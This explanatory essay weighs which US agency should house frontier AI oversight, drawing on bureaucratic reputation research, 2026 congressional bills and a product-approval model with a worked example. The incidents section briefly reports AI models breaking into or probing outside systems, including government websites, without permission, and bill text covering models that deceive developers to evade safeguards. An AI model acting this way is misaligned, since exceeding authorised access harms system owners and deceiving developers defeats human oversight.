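# Which Kind of Agency Should House Frontier AI Oversight? The Evidence from Research on Bureaucratic Reputation

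## The choice to be made and the agencies on offer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies build them, and governments have started to oversee what those companies release. Governments could give this work to a trade department, a standards institute, an intelligence agency, an energy department or a new body. An agency that gets part of the work is the home agency for that part. The choice matters partly because an existing agency already has staff, habits and a bureaucratic reputation, which is political scientists' term for what outsiders believe about an agency's abilities, purposes and duties.

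A law must define frontier AI more precisely than "most capable". Most of the American bills define it by computing power, as any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Bill text from the Office of Senator Mark Warner of Virginia (2026) instead defines it by ability. It covers any model that performs at a high level, or that someone could modify to do so, on tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. Counting operations is easier than assessing danger, but better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing, so a risky model may fall below the threshold. Warner's definition avoids that problem, but somebody must test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

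### What an overseer does

Oversight has five functions: testing models, setting standards, approving or blocking release, investigating incidents, and enforcing rules. These call for quite different people, so one office may not be suited to all of them.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have government testers simulate attacks, using techniques at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. Some of the tests would be classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An agency running these tests needs AI engineers, weapons scientists with security clearances, a great deal of computing power and access to the model itself, but it does not need the power to punish anyone.

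Setting standards involves as much legal work as engineering. Under the version of the FRONTIER Act that two House members introduced in July 2026, a Commerce Department official would write minimum requirements for companies' safety plans. The official would have to use notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers public responses before finalizing it. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the official would have 180 days to do this, which is fast for a federal rule.

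Blocking a release takes legal authority and some courage. The Commerce Department has already done it without a law written for that purpose. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, which cut off public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to expand the release.

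Oversight also involves investigating incidents that happen despite precautions. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. The targets of OpenAI's models included US and Australian government websites. An investigator has to reconstruct what the model did and why, much as crash investigators do with an aircraft, and can start only if firms are required to report incidents. Under the July FRONTIER text, firms would have to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards, even if nobody has been harmed. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the deadline at 72 hours.

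Finally, enforcement requires people who can win in court. The same July text sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the ordinary duties. The US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opt in would bring those cases, not the Commerce official who writes the rules. So even a bill with one obvious home for oversight divides the functions a little.

### Who could do it

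The US Department of Commerce is the trade department among the agencies on offer. Its main job is to help American companies sell their products, though it also controls exports of sensitive technology. It houses CAISSI, the government's AI testing center, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is known for careful measurement and for technical standards that firms adopt voluntarily. It has little experience issuing orders.

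The third option is a security or intelligence agency, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The NSA is widely respected for its technical skill, and it does most of its work in secret.

The Department of Energy owns the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. It runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and knows how to handle secrets and dangerous science together. Biometric Update expects both civil-liberties advocates and industry to ask why an energy agency should decide which AI models reach the market, which is a fair question.

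The last option is a new independent regulator or board, whose leaders would not report to a cabinet secretary with other priorities. It would start with no reputation. That would free it from old loyalties, but it would have to hire all its staff, write all its procedures and earn trust from scratch while the companies kept releasing models.

Oversight can go wrong in any of these agencies, and people tend to call every such failure "capture". Strictly defined, regulatory capture happens when an industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and toward itself. If a president tells an agency to go easy on AI companies because he likes economic growth, the result may look just like capture, but it isn't capture unless the companies brought it about.

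An agency has competing mandates when its duties conflict, such as promoting an industry and policing it. These conflicts can do damage even if no company lobbies, and Congress can write them into the law that creates an agency. A 2024 Senate bill for an AI safety office declared, in a single sentence, that the government should address extreme risks from AI and make sure the American industry keeps its lead over foreign adversaries. Both aims are reasonable, but an official facing a worrying test result and a company eager to launch has to choose between them.

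Organizational identity, the staff's shared view of what their agency is for, is harder to see from outside. It shapes what the staff count as good work. A measurement scientist may be proud of a test that other laboratories can repeat, while an intelligence officer may be proud of finding a flaw that nobody else knows about. If both examined the same model, they could produce quite different reports, even if neither was lazy or corrupt.

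### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have mostly settled on the Department of Commerce. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three most developed proposals on 4 December 2026: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a new regulator in Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the main alternatives and one predecessor.

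| Bill | Home | Who examines the model | Hold over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised, 2026) | Commerce | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Commerce | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, 2026) | Commerce | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release |
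| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy | Energy Department program, with outside testers where feasible | No release unless the developer takes part in testing |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (2026) | NIST and NSA | NSA, before release | Daily fines for firms that do not comply |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Commerce | The developer, using a government test that officials then review | Under Secretary can prohibit release |

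The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version. The July text gave nearly all the authority to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. That official would license private "independent verification organizations", and the largest developers would each have to retain one to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. This comes close to delegated certification, in which a regulator lets private bodies or a firm's own employees make safety findings on its behalf. The sponsors evidently saw that the verifiers might lose their independence from the industry, because they also told Congress's auditors to report on it every year.

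A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and ignoring an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. The office behind this serious power looked under-resourced, since the July summary lists no appropriation and no special authority to hire experts. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. It leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits, transparency and incident reports.

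Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Of the three Commerce bills, it comes closest to approval regulation, in which a firm must test a product and the regulator may block its release based on the results. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. That seems right for the GPT-5.6 episode, although a company that needs a license knows in advance whom to ask for it.

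The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. When they published an outline in November, Maloy described the bill as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the December draft, these outsiders would be government employees who work inside the companies and test models before the companies use them, even internally. CAISSI could also limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability and require human oversight of AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. That is a long time in this field, though probably not too long for an office that must first find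 evaluators.

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would instead give the job to the Department of Energy. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since 29 September 2025. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to start a testing program. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and a firm that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The penalty is for skipping the test, so on this description a developer that cooperated and got an alarming result could still release the model. Within 360 days the Secretary would propose a permanent system to Congress, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators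 were still pressing for a vote in September 2026 and told their leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough".

Other members would bring in the security agencies. Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, from July 2026, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based in NIST but send the models to the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA their weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow a model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

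Warner also sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, the AI Safety Board bill that failed in the Senate. On 29 September he asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The same day, the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that promised internal controls and outside auditors.

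An earlier proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce within 180 days. The office's head would have been an Under Secretary with national security experience who needed Senate confirmation, a check that the July FRONTIER text left out. The office could have taken up to 90 days to review a model and then forbidden its release, but only over chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Mitt Romney and his four cosponsors did not expect Commerce to have all the necessary expertise, so their bill had Energy, the NSA and other agencies lend it staff. The bill also let NIST advise developers and put the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of the rules on protecting model weights.

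The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have written CAISSI into law, given it $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, and let it pay experts above the usual federal scale, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commerce Secretary would have chosen its director. The draft would also have moved the center out of NIST and given it what LawAI, a legal research group, calls a "quasi-regulatory role". A month later, the FRONTIER Act replaced the center with the new Under Secretary and dropped the $100 million.

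All the pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The choice of agency is still open, though drafters tend to favor Commerce.

### Judging a home

A good home agency has to pass three tests. The first is rigor, which means that its staff find the real dangers and the agency acts on them even when acting is expensive or embarrassing. The second is resistance to capture. AI companies know more about their models than any government does, and they can pay an evaluator several times a public salary, so an agency will depend on them for information and lose staff to them. Its judgments have to remain sound despite this.

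The third test is public legitimacy. People should accept that the agency has the right to decide, even when they would have decided differently. This test is easy to neglect while hiring engineers, and it can conflict with the first. The NSA, for example, could probably put together a strong testing team, but it would have to ask the public to trust results that it mostly could not publish.

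## What reputation research says about why agencies act as they do

Officials work hard to influence what outsiders think of their agency. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, built a theory of agency behavior on this observation. He studied American departments from the Civil War to the 1920s, and later the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States. He wanted to explain why some agencies get their way against powerful politicians and rich industries, while others with just as much legal authority do not.

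### Audiences and what they judge

An agency's reputation consists of beliefs held by many groups, which Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, call its audiences. An audience is any group whose judgment matters to the agency, such as legislators, firms, scientists, courts, foreign regulators or the public. Each sees a different and usually small part of the agency's work, so one agency can have several reputations at once. In *Science and Politics at the FDA*, a 2010 interview in Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter said that the same organization can show a "good cop face" to some audiences and a "bad cop face" to others.

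Reputation has four dimensions. An agency has a good performative reputation if people think it gets results, and a good technical one if they think it has the expertise. Its moral reputation depends on whether people believe it is honest and protects them, and its procedural reputation depends on whether they believe it follows fair and lawful process. An agency can have a good reputation on one dimension and a poor one on another, since a laboratory with excellent engineers, for example, may still miss an important flaw.

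The demands on an agency's reputation can also conflict. Suppose a developer wants to launch a model in two weeks, but government testers need two months to examine it properly. If the testers finish in two weeks, the developer and the White House will be pleased, but outside researchers will find the tests superficial. If they take two months, the researchers will be happier, but the developer may sue over a delay that no law allows. Publishing the results would reassure the public that the testers are honest, but it would alarm security officials, who would see the results as a guide for attackers.

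Officials therefore have to choose which dimension to stress with which audience. Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, calls this "prioritizing" (in *Taking Stock*, a review of research on how regulators communicate).

An audience can hurt an agency without having any legal power over it. *The promise of bureaucratic reputation approaches for the EU regulatory state* (Busuioc and Rimkutė, 2019) gives the example of the weedkiller glyphosate. The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU, concluded that glyphosate probably does not cause cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, publicly disagreed. National regulators, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, later sided with the food authority. By then the technical disagreement had also become a moral one, and the food authority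 still faced accusations of undue influence and an investigation by the European Parliament, and had to keep explaining itself in public. An AI agency would run the same risk whenever a foreign institute or a private evaluator tested the same model and got a different result.

### From reputation to power

In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, wanted Congress to transfer the national forests from the Department of the Interior to his bureau. The Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon, had denounced the idea on the House floor two years earlier. Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, describes how Pinchot beat him. Pinchot publicized his bureau's work on a huge scale and convinced much of the press that nobody else knew as much about forestry. He also won the support of groups that agreed on little else, including the Audubon Society,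 women's clubs, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. Congress approved the transfer. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that nobody had contemplated in the act, which angered politicians, but they could do little about it.

Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when its officials do what they think best and politicians defer even though they would prefer something else. To gain autonomy, an agency needs a reputation for providing something that legislators cannot easily get elsewhere. That reputation also has to win it supporters from different parties, regions and interests, because a single party can lose an election and a single industry will want favors in return. Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) similarly argue in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* that a politician gives in if opposing the agency would forfeit benefits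 that the public recognizes, or if the agency's coalition can make opposition politically damaging.

The Department of the Interior shows that formal authority can achieve little without a strong reputation. It controlled vast public lands and distributed billions of dollars in Civil War pensions, so it had beneficiaries in every state. Yet Carpenter considers it perhaps the feeblest agency in American government before the New Deal. He compared it with Agriculture and the Post Office, using more than 50,000 pages of primary documents and data on more than 7,000 civil servants. Agriculture was small and scientific, while the Post Office was enormous and had few scientists of note, so neither size nor scientific credentials can explain why both succeeded. But three departments are a small sample, and they differed in many other ways.

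Legislators who defer to an agency may let it write its own law. Harvey Wiley, who ran the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry, campaigned for twenty years for a national pure food and drug law. By 1905 he was a household name and more than a hundred organizations supported him, and he and his colleagues wrote the act that Congress passed in 1906. Courts may defer too. *Ruling by Repute* (Guo 2019) reports that judges have said an agency's reputation may influence them subconsciously, although it has no place in legal doctrine.

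Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the FDA has three kinds of power. Directive power is the ability to order companies to do things, such as meet manufacturing requirements. Gatekeeping power comes from the ability to veto a product. Conceptual power is the ability to shape the vocabulary and methods that everyone in a field uses. The FDA did this with the three phases of clinical trials, which regulators around the world have copied.

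In AI, the FRONTIER Act's rules for safety plans would give officials directive power, and the MONITOR Act would make them gatekeepers. A standards institute could have conceptual power without either of these powers, for instance by defining what counts as an adequate test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. But drug companies learned the FDA's vocabulary partly because they needed its approval, so it is uncertain how widely an institute's definitions would spread if it could not withhold approval.

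Gatekeeping happens mostly out of public view, because most drug companies give up before the FDA rejects a product. Carpenter, whose book on the FDA is reviewed in Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, gives the example of a firm that abandons a promising drug midway through trials because it expects the FDA to refuse it. The FDA has taken no action, and the press rarely reports the firm's decision. This makes a regulator's record hard to interpret, since one that never refuses anything may be weak, or so credible that firms don't bring it bad products.

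According to the publisher's description of Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), the FDA's reputation is the main source of its power and also one of its ultimate constraints. Admitting a mistake hurts officials whose standing depends on good judgment. Bertelli and Busuioc draw on the same book to argue that agencies are slow to reverse their decisions. If that holds for AI, an agency that has cleared a dangerous model may notice the danger later than others do.

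### What regulators say and when they keep quiet

Carpenter advises anyone explaining what a regulator does to "look at the audience, and look at the threats". *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence* (Maor, Gilad and Bloom 2013) applies that advice to Israel's banking regulator. The researchers collected the regulator's responses to opinions that people expressed about it in public between 1998 and mid-2009, coded them by content, and compared its areas of work. The regulator tended to stay silent where its reputation was already strong and on issues outside its jurisdiction. It responded when the opinion concerned a core part of its job in which its reputation was weaker or still forming.

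This makes sense if replying can hurt an agency. Answering a critic draws attention to the criticism and ties the agency to the problem, so officials do better to stay silent unless the agency's reputation is too weak to let the criticism stand. A young AI testing unit, which has had little time to build a reputation, can therefore be expected to reply often. Silence is harder to interpret, because a security agency that ignores complaints about its AI tests may feel confident or may think of AI as somebody else's job.

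The same researchers then studied what the regulator said when it did respond between 1996 and 2012 (Gilad, Maor and Bloom, 2015, *Organizational reputation, the content of public allegations, and regulatory communication*). The regulator was more inclined to acknowledge a problem when critics called regulation too lenient, though it mostly blamed others, and more inclined to deny the charge when they called regulation excessive. After a dangerous release, then, an AI agency might well agree that something went wrong but blame the developer, or Congress for not giving it more authority.

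Maor reports a similar pattern at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. When concern about having to reverse a policy was high, the Fed concentrated on credit easing and financial stability, where its reputation was weak or new, and said less about inflation. Braun and Düsterhöft, in *Noisy Politics, Quiet Technocrats*, note that case studies have found central banks using silence to stay out of political fights, even though central bankers say they believe in transparency.

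The Israeli evidence comes from a single regulator, and some critics suspect that journalists' habits affect which messages get reported as much as the agency's strategy does. Maor replies that agencies treat their strong and weak areas differently, which shows planning. That seems fair, but a bigger limitation is that these studies measure what regulators say, and a regulator could answer every critic well without testing anything. Maor himself lists the link between regulators' words and actions as a subject for future research.

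### Capture, mission and turf

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known rival account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and gets it designed for its own benefit. Firms organize because they are few and each has a lot at stake, while members of the public each have too little at stake to do the same. The industry can also supply the votes and money that politicians need. Stigler found, for example, that American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and railroads had less to lose from them.

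Carpenter argues that capture cannot explain most of the FDA's history, because the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many expansions of its power. This is good evidence against the idea that industry always asks for its own regulation. But Stigler allowed for exceptions, and a rule that large companies fight at first may later protect them from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. *Regulating by Repute*, a law review article on Carpenter's FDA book, asks why regulation thrives wherever markets do if it is as prone to corruption and decay as pessimists think.

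James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, looked inside the agency instead. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he described an organization's culture as its lasting way of thinking about its central tasks, and said that an organization has a mission when its people widely share and endorse that culture. This is close to what later writers call organizational identity. A strong mission lets managers trust their staff without constant supervision. But staff put less energy into tasks that don't fit the mission, and may resist taking them on at all. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug investigations for years, partly because he feared that bribes would corrupt his agents. Carpenter's focus on reputation could also explain this case, since a bribery scandal would have ruined the bureau's name.

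Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about 15 years, says that regulators serve their own interests by seeking new responsibilities and bigger budgets. He makes this argument in *Drug Kingpin* (2010), a critical review of Carpenter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Carpenter disagrees, and told *Pharmaceutical Executive* that FDA officials usually want authority only when they think they can use it for public health. Hoover's refusal also counts against Miller's view, because an official who only wanted a bigger agency would have taken the work.

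These accounts differ most in what they predict for a new unit inside an existing agency, which is what most of the AI bills would create. In Stigler's theory, the choice of agency matters little. AI developers are few and very rich, so the unit would come to favor them in any department unless another organized industry, such as banks worried about hacking, pushed the other way. In Wilson's account, the choice is close to decisive, because the unit's staff would depend on the larger agency for promotion and money and would either adopt its view of good work or be ignored.

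Carpenter's view lies between these. He holds that the parent department's audiences set an agency's starting point, but that middle-level officials can build a separate reputation if they provide something unique and win over a diverse coalition. The Department of Agriculture offers two good examples. It officially represented farmers in the government, yet its Forest Service imposed fees and restrictions on ranchers, and its Chemistry Bureau wrote a law to police food. The FDA regulates under that law's successors. An unlikely parent department can therefore produce a serious regulator, though the Chemistry Bureau needed twenty years to get its law, and AI officials probably don't have that long.

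Researchers could test these accounts against each other by watching an oversight unit over time. If the unit softens whenever developers lobby, regardless of which agency houses it, the evidence would favor Stigler's account. If it keeps its parent agency's habits even after gaining outside allies, the evidence would favor Wilson's. If it first gains outside allies and then starts to defy its parent, the evidence would favor Carpenter's.

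### What to expect from an AI unit in each home

Carpenter developed his theory on forests, mail and medicines, so applying it to AI offices produces hypotheses, which their actual records may contradict.

The Department of Commerce answers to exporters, investors and a White House that wants growth. Its leaders have most to fear from being accused of holding American companies back. An AI office there would probably settle problems with developers in private, firmly deny that it overregulates, and block models mainly when national security officials want it to. It could do better if it had its own scientists and published under its own name, so that researchers, journalists and insurers came to value it separately from the department. This prediction would be wrong if the office repeatedly refused models on ordinary safety grounds, against the Secretary's wishes and before it had any outside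 allies.

NIST staff depend on their technical reputation because firms are usually free to ignore the agency's standards. An AI unit at NIST would likely produce careful tests that other laboratories can repeat, and it could gain considerable conceptual power. It would probably avoid vetoing releases, because a veto can turn a cooperative firm into an opponent in court and often has to rest on evidence that a measurement scientist would call preliminary. If critics called the unit soft, its officials would say that their job is to measure. It would be surprising if they asked Congress for the power to block releases.

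The audiences that matter to the NSA are the president, the military, allied intelligence services and a few congressional committees. They reward results and secrecy. If reputation drives its behavior, the agency should be good at finding flaws that a foreign enemy could exploit, less interested in harms to ordinary users, and quiet about its work. Evidence for this prediction is thin, because Carpenter left the military and the State Department out of his study. He explained that presidents have more authority over foreign policy, so the autonomy of such agencies is a different matter. If the NSA regularly published its AI test results and invited outside researchers to check them, that would count against the prediction.

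The Department of Energy can offer something unique because its weapons laboratories employ scientists who are legally allowed to know whether a model's advice on building a nuclear device is sound. Those scientists would probably welcome the work and do it well. Deciding whether a chatbot may go on sale, however, would involve the department with software companies, consumer groups and app developers, among whom it has no particular reputation, and a failure could damage its standing in fields it cares about more. Its leaders would therefore probably prefer to give technical advice and let someone else block the release. If they competed hard for the power to block releases, this prediction would be wrong.

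Because a new regulator would start with no reputation, the theory implies that its officials will explain themselves constantly and look for an early, visible success. They will also be vulnerable if their first controversial decision comes before they have supporters. Legal independence would not fix this. Carpenter argues that the independent commissions of the early twentieth century mostly took orders from whichever coalition ran Congress. In 1913 Congress told one of them, the Interstate Commerce Commission, to value the railroads' assets and expected the work to take a decade. The commission doubled in size, and even its crudest estimates were not ready until 1933. If a new AI body resisted both Congress and the developers in its first year, without a strong staff or a broad coalition, that would be evidence against Carpenter's argument.

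### Objections to the theory

An agency's reputation can differ from its performance. Bertelli and Busuioc point to the Financial Services Authority, which regulated British banks until the government abolished it after the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, industry, government and foreign regulators admired its light touch, and others imitated it, but it had badly underestimated the risks. They also cite an experiment in which Saar Alon-Barkat and Sharon Gilad showed people familiar symbols of public organizations. The symbols improved their attitudes and could make up for their experience of poor service.

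Carpenter replies that the strong reputations he studied rested on real ability, and that agencies with good reputations had more talent and cohesion than the others. Both accounts can be true, because officials have a reason to do good work when their audience can check it, and a reason to polish the agency's image when that is all the audience sees. Outside researchers with access to models and test methods would therefore help a great deal. The British regulator's admirers had learned of its failings only from the crash.

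A harder complaint to answer is that reputation can explain any outcome after the fact. An agency that blocks a model can be said to be protecting its moral reputation, and one that approves it to be protecting its performative reputation. Maor, Gilad and Bloom partly answer this with a claim that could have been proved wrong. It would have failed if the regulator they studied had responded to critics most often where its reputation was strongest. But they studied only one regulator, and the theory has no general rule for which audience will prevail when several are angry at once. Anyone applying it to AI agencies should say beforehand which audience they expect to matter most and what behavior would prove them wrong.

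The economist Robin Hanson thinks that Carpenter admires the FDA for the wrong thing. In *Regulator Status*, a blog post on Carpenter's 2010 book, Hanson argues that the FDA earned its reputation through scientific prestige, which is different from being good at weighing the harms, benefits and costs of drugs. In his view, people like to be associated with impressive scientists and rarely ask whether the rules are too strict or too weak. One of his readers replied that prestige and skill at the job are different but can coexist, which is true but doesn't refute Hanson's point. His argument leaves Carpenter's account of why agencies become powerful largely intact, but it seriously weakens any hope that powerful agencies will choose well. An AI unit that wanted prestige might assign its best people to impressive tests of advanced models and neglect to check whether companies had fixed the last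 set of flaws.

An agency with many admirers may escape democratic control. Bertelli and Busuioc accept that reputation can lead to better policy, but they worry that legislators lose the incentive to supervise an agency that important groups admire, because criticizing it reduces their own support and gains them little. Admirers are also less likely to complain, and members of Congress often investigate only after a complaint. Bertelli and Busuioc cite Amy Zegart's finding that intelligence agencies also get weak oversight, because few voters follow their work and the interest groups are weak. Placing AI testing in the NSA would put it in an agency that Congress already has little incentive to supervise.

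Bertelli and Busuioc argue that an agency's audience can be diverse without being representative. This answers defenders of the theory, who can say that audiences also discipline an agency and that a broad coalition is a kind of representation. The argument seems right for AI, where the people who follow an agency most closely will be developers, researchers and safety groups, none of whom the public elected. Congress could require audits of the agency on a fixed schedule so that supervision did not depend on complaints, but members would have to read the audits even when nobody had complained.

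## A model of product approval and its tests on drug reviews

A mathematical model makes it harder for a theory to explain every outcome after the fact. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, built one for regulators that decide when a product may go on sale. He started from a pattern at the FDA, which approves drugs from large, long-established companies faster than drugs from small, new ones. Following Stigler's advice to work out a regulation's purpose from its effects, many researchers read this pattern as capture. Carpenter showed that large companies would still get faster approval even if every company had the same political influence and made equally good products.

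### When to stop waiting

In Carpenter's model, a company submits a drug, and the regulator already knows how well it works. The regulator doesn't know the drug's danger, meaning the number of people it would harm in a given period. Clinical trials provide evidence on this bit by bit, but chance affects the results. After a review of length t, in which the trials have shown a total harm of x, the regulator's best estimate is:

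estimated danger = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

Here m is the average danger of drugs in general, s is how much drugs vary around that average, and σ² is how noisy the trials are. The estimate starts close to m and later depends mostly on the trial results. After time t, the remaining uncertainty is 1/(1/s + t/σ²). If s and σ² both equal 1, the uncertainty halves in the first unit of time but takes nine units to fall to a tenth of its starting value. Each extra month of waiting therefore teaches the regulator less than the one before.

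The agency benefits politically from approving a drug, and benefits more if many patients have the disease, if they and their allies lobby hard, and if the drug works well. It also loses reputation in proportion to the harm the drug later does. Carpenter assumes that a recall cannot restore this reputation, because observers will already have decided that the agency chose badly. An AI model that runs on its developer's own servers is easier to withdraw than a drug, but the damage to the agency's reputation would be much the same.

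Carpenter's regulator waits to approve a drug until its estimate of the danger falls below the break-even point, where the expected benefit of approval equals the expected harm. It waits because approving now means giving up the chance to learn something that would change its mind. Its standard is strictest at the start, when it has most to learn, and relaxes toward the break-even point as the uncertainty shrinks. It approves the drug once the harm to its reputation from waiting longer exceeds the harm from the mistakes that waiting might prevent. It behaves this way even though it is not averse to risk itself.

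Very quick approvals are therefore rare in the model, even for good drugs. Some drugs never meet the standard, and they wait forever because Carpenter's regulator can't reject them. When he was writing, the FDA didn't formally reject drugs either. It called them "not approvable", and the company could come back with more data.

### Why large companies get faster answers

A drug's danger depends partly on how careful its maker is, and the regulator learns about a company from everything it submits. When a familiar company sends in a new drug, the regulator begins with less uncertainty, gains less by waiting, and approves sooner. Large companies submit more drugs, so they benefit most. Even a familiar company with a worse safety record than average may get approval sooner than a newcomer with an identical drug, provided that its record isn't too bad and the review is fairly short.

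The first companies to treat a disease also get faster approval, because patients with no treatment press the agency hardest. Carpenter assumes that patients stop pressing once they have a drug that works for them, even if a better or cheaper one is on the way. His example is AIDS activists, who swamped the FDA's headquarters while it was reviewing the drug ddI but protested the price of another drug, AZT, by chaining themselves up at the New York Stock Exchange.

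Suppose that 100 people have a disease and each new drug cures half of those who take it. The first drug cures 50 people. The second can cure only 25 more, because 50 patients no longer need it, and the third adds 12.5. Even if the second drug cured 90% of those who took it, it would add only 45 cures and so be worth less to the agency than the first. This example leaves out the agency's expectations about drugs still in development, which Carpenter includes. Large companies can better afford to enter new markets early, so they also tend to get the advantage of being first.

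None of this proves that any actual regulator is honest. If large companies have political influence, it adds to both advantages in the model. But Carpenter suggests ways to tell the explanations apart. If the advantage of large companies shrinks or disappears once researchers account for how many products each has submitted before, that favors learning over capture as the explanation. Under capture theory, the advantage of being first should also depend on how well the companies are organized, while in Carpenter's model it depends on how well the patients are organized.

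An honest AI agency would probably come to approve models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google faster than models from a newcomer, and critics would call this capture. Carpenter's statistical test won't settle that argument soon, because a handful of developers with a few models each provide too little data. Researchers would have to read the files to see whether reviewers skipped questions because they knew the answers or because somebody told them to. The advantage of being first may be weaker in AI, since people who have a good model still want the next one. An agency can also lose its familiarity with developers. Carpenter notes that officials who leave take their knowledge of companies with them, and AI evaluators can leave for well-paid jobs.

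### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers and a much simpler rule than Carpenter's. An agency must either approve an AI model or hold it back, and p is the chance that the model is dangerous. The agency receives blame L if it approves a dangerous model and blame D if it holds back a safe one. Its expected blame is p × L if it approves and (1 − p) × D if it holds back, so approving brings less expected blame when p is below D/(D + L).

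If L is 100, a cautious agency, which hears few complaints about delay and has a D of 5, approves a model only if p is at most 4.8%. A hurried agency with a D of 50 approves a model if p is at most 33.3%, though its scientists may be just as good.

Both start by believing that a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. They have a test that 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones pass. Of 100 such models, 63 safe ones and 6 dangerous ones would pass, so a model that has passed has a 6 in 69 chance of being dangerous, or 8.7%. A second, independent pass lowers the chance to 2.1%.

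| Tests passed | Chance that the model is dangerous | Cautious agency (D = 5) | Hurried agency (D = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Holds back | Approves |
| One | 8.7% | Holds back | Approves |
| Two | 2.1% | Approves | Approves |

The cautious agency requires a product to pass two tests before approving it, while the hurried agency requires none. This large gap arises only because the agencies will have to listen to complaints from different people.

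The threshold describes only what an agency does when it has to decide today. The example leaves out the value of waiting to learn, which is central to Carpenter's model. If the hurried agency approves at once, its expected blame is 30. If it runs one test first and holds back any model that fails, its expected blame falls to 9.5, of which 6 comes from dangerous models that pass and 3.5 from safe ones that fail. It should run the test unless the delay is worse for it than 20.5 units of blame.

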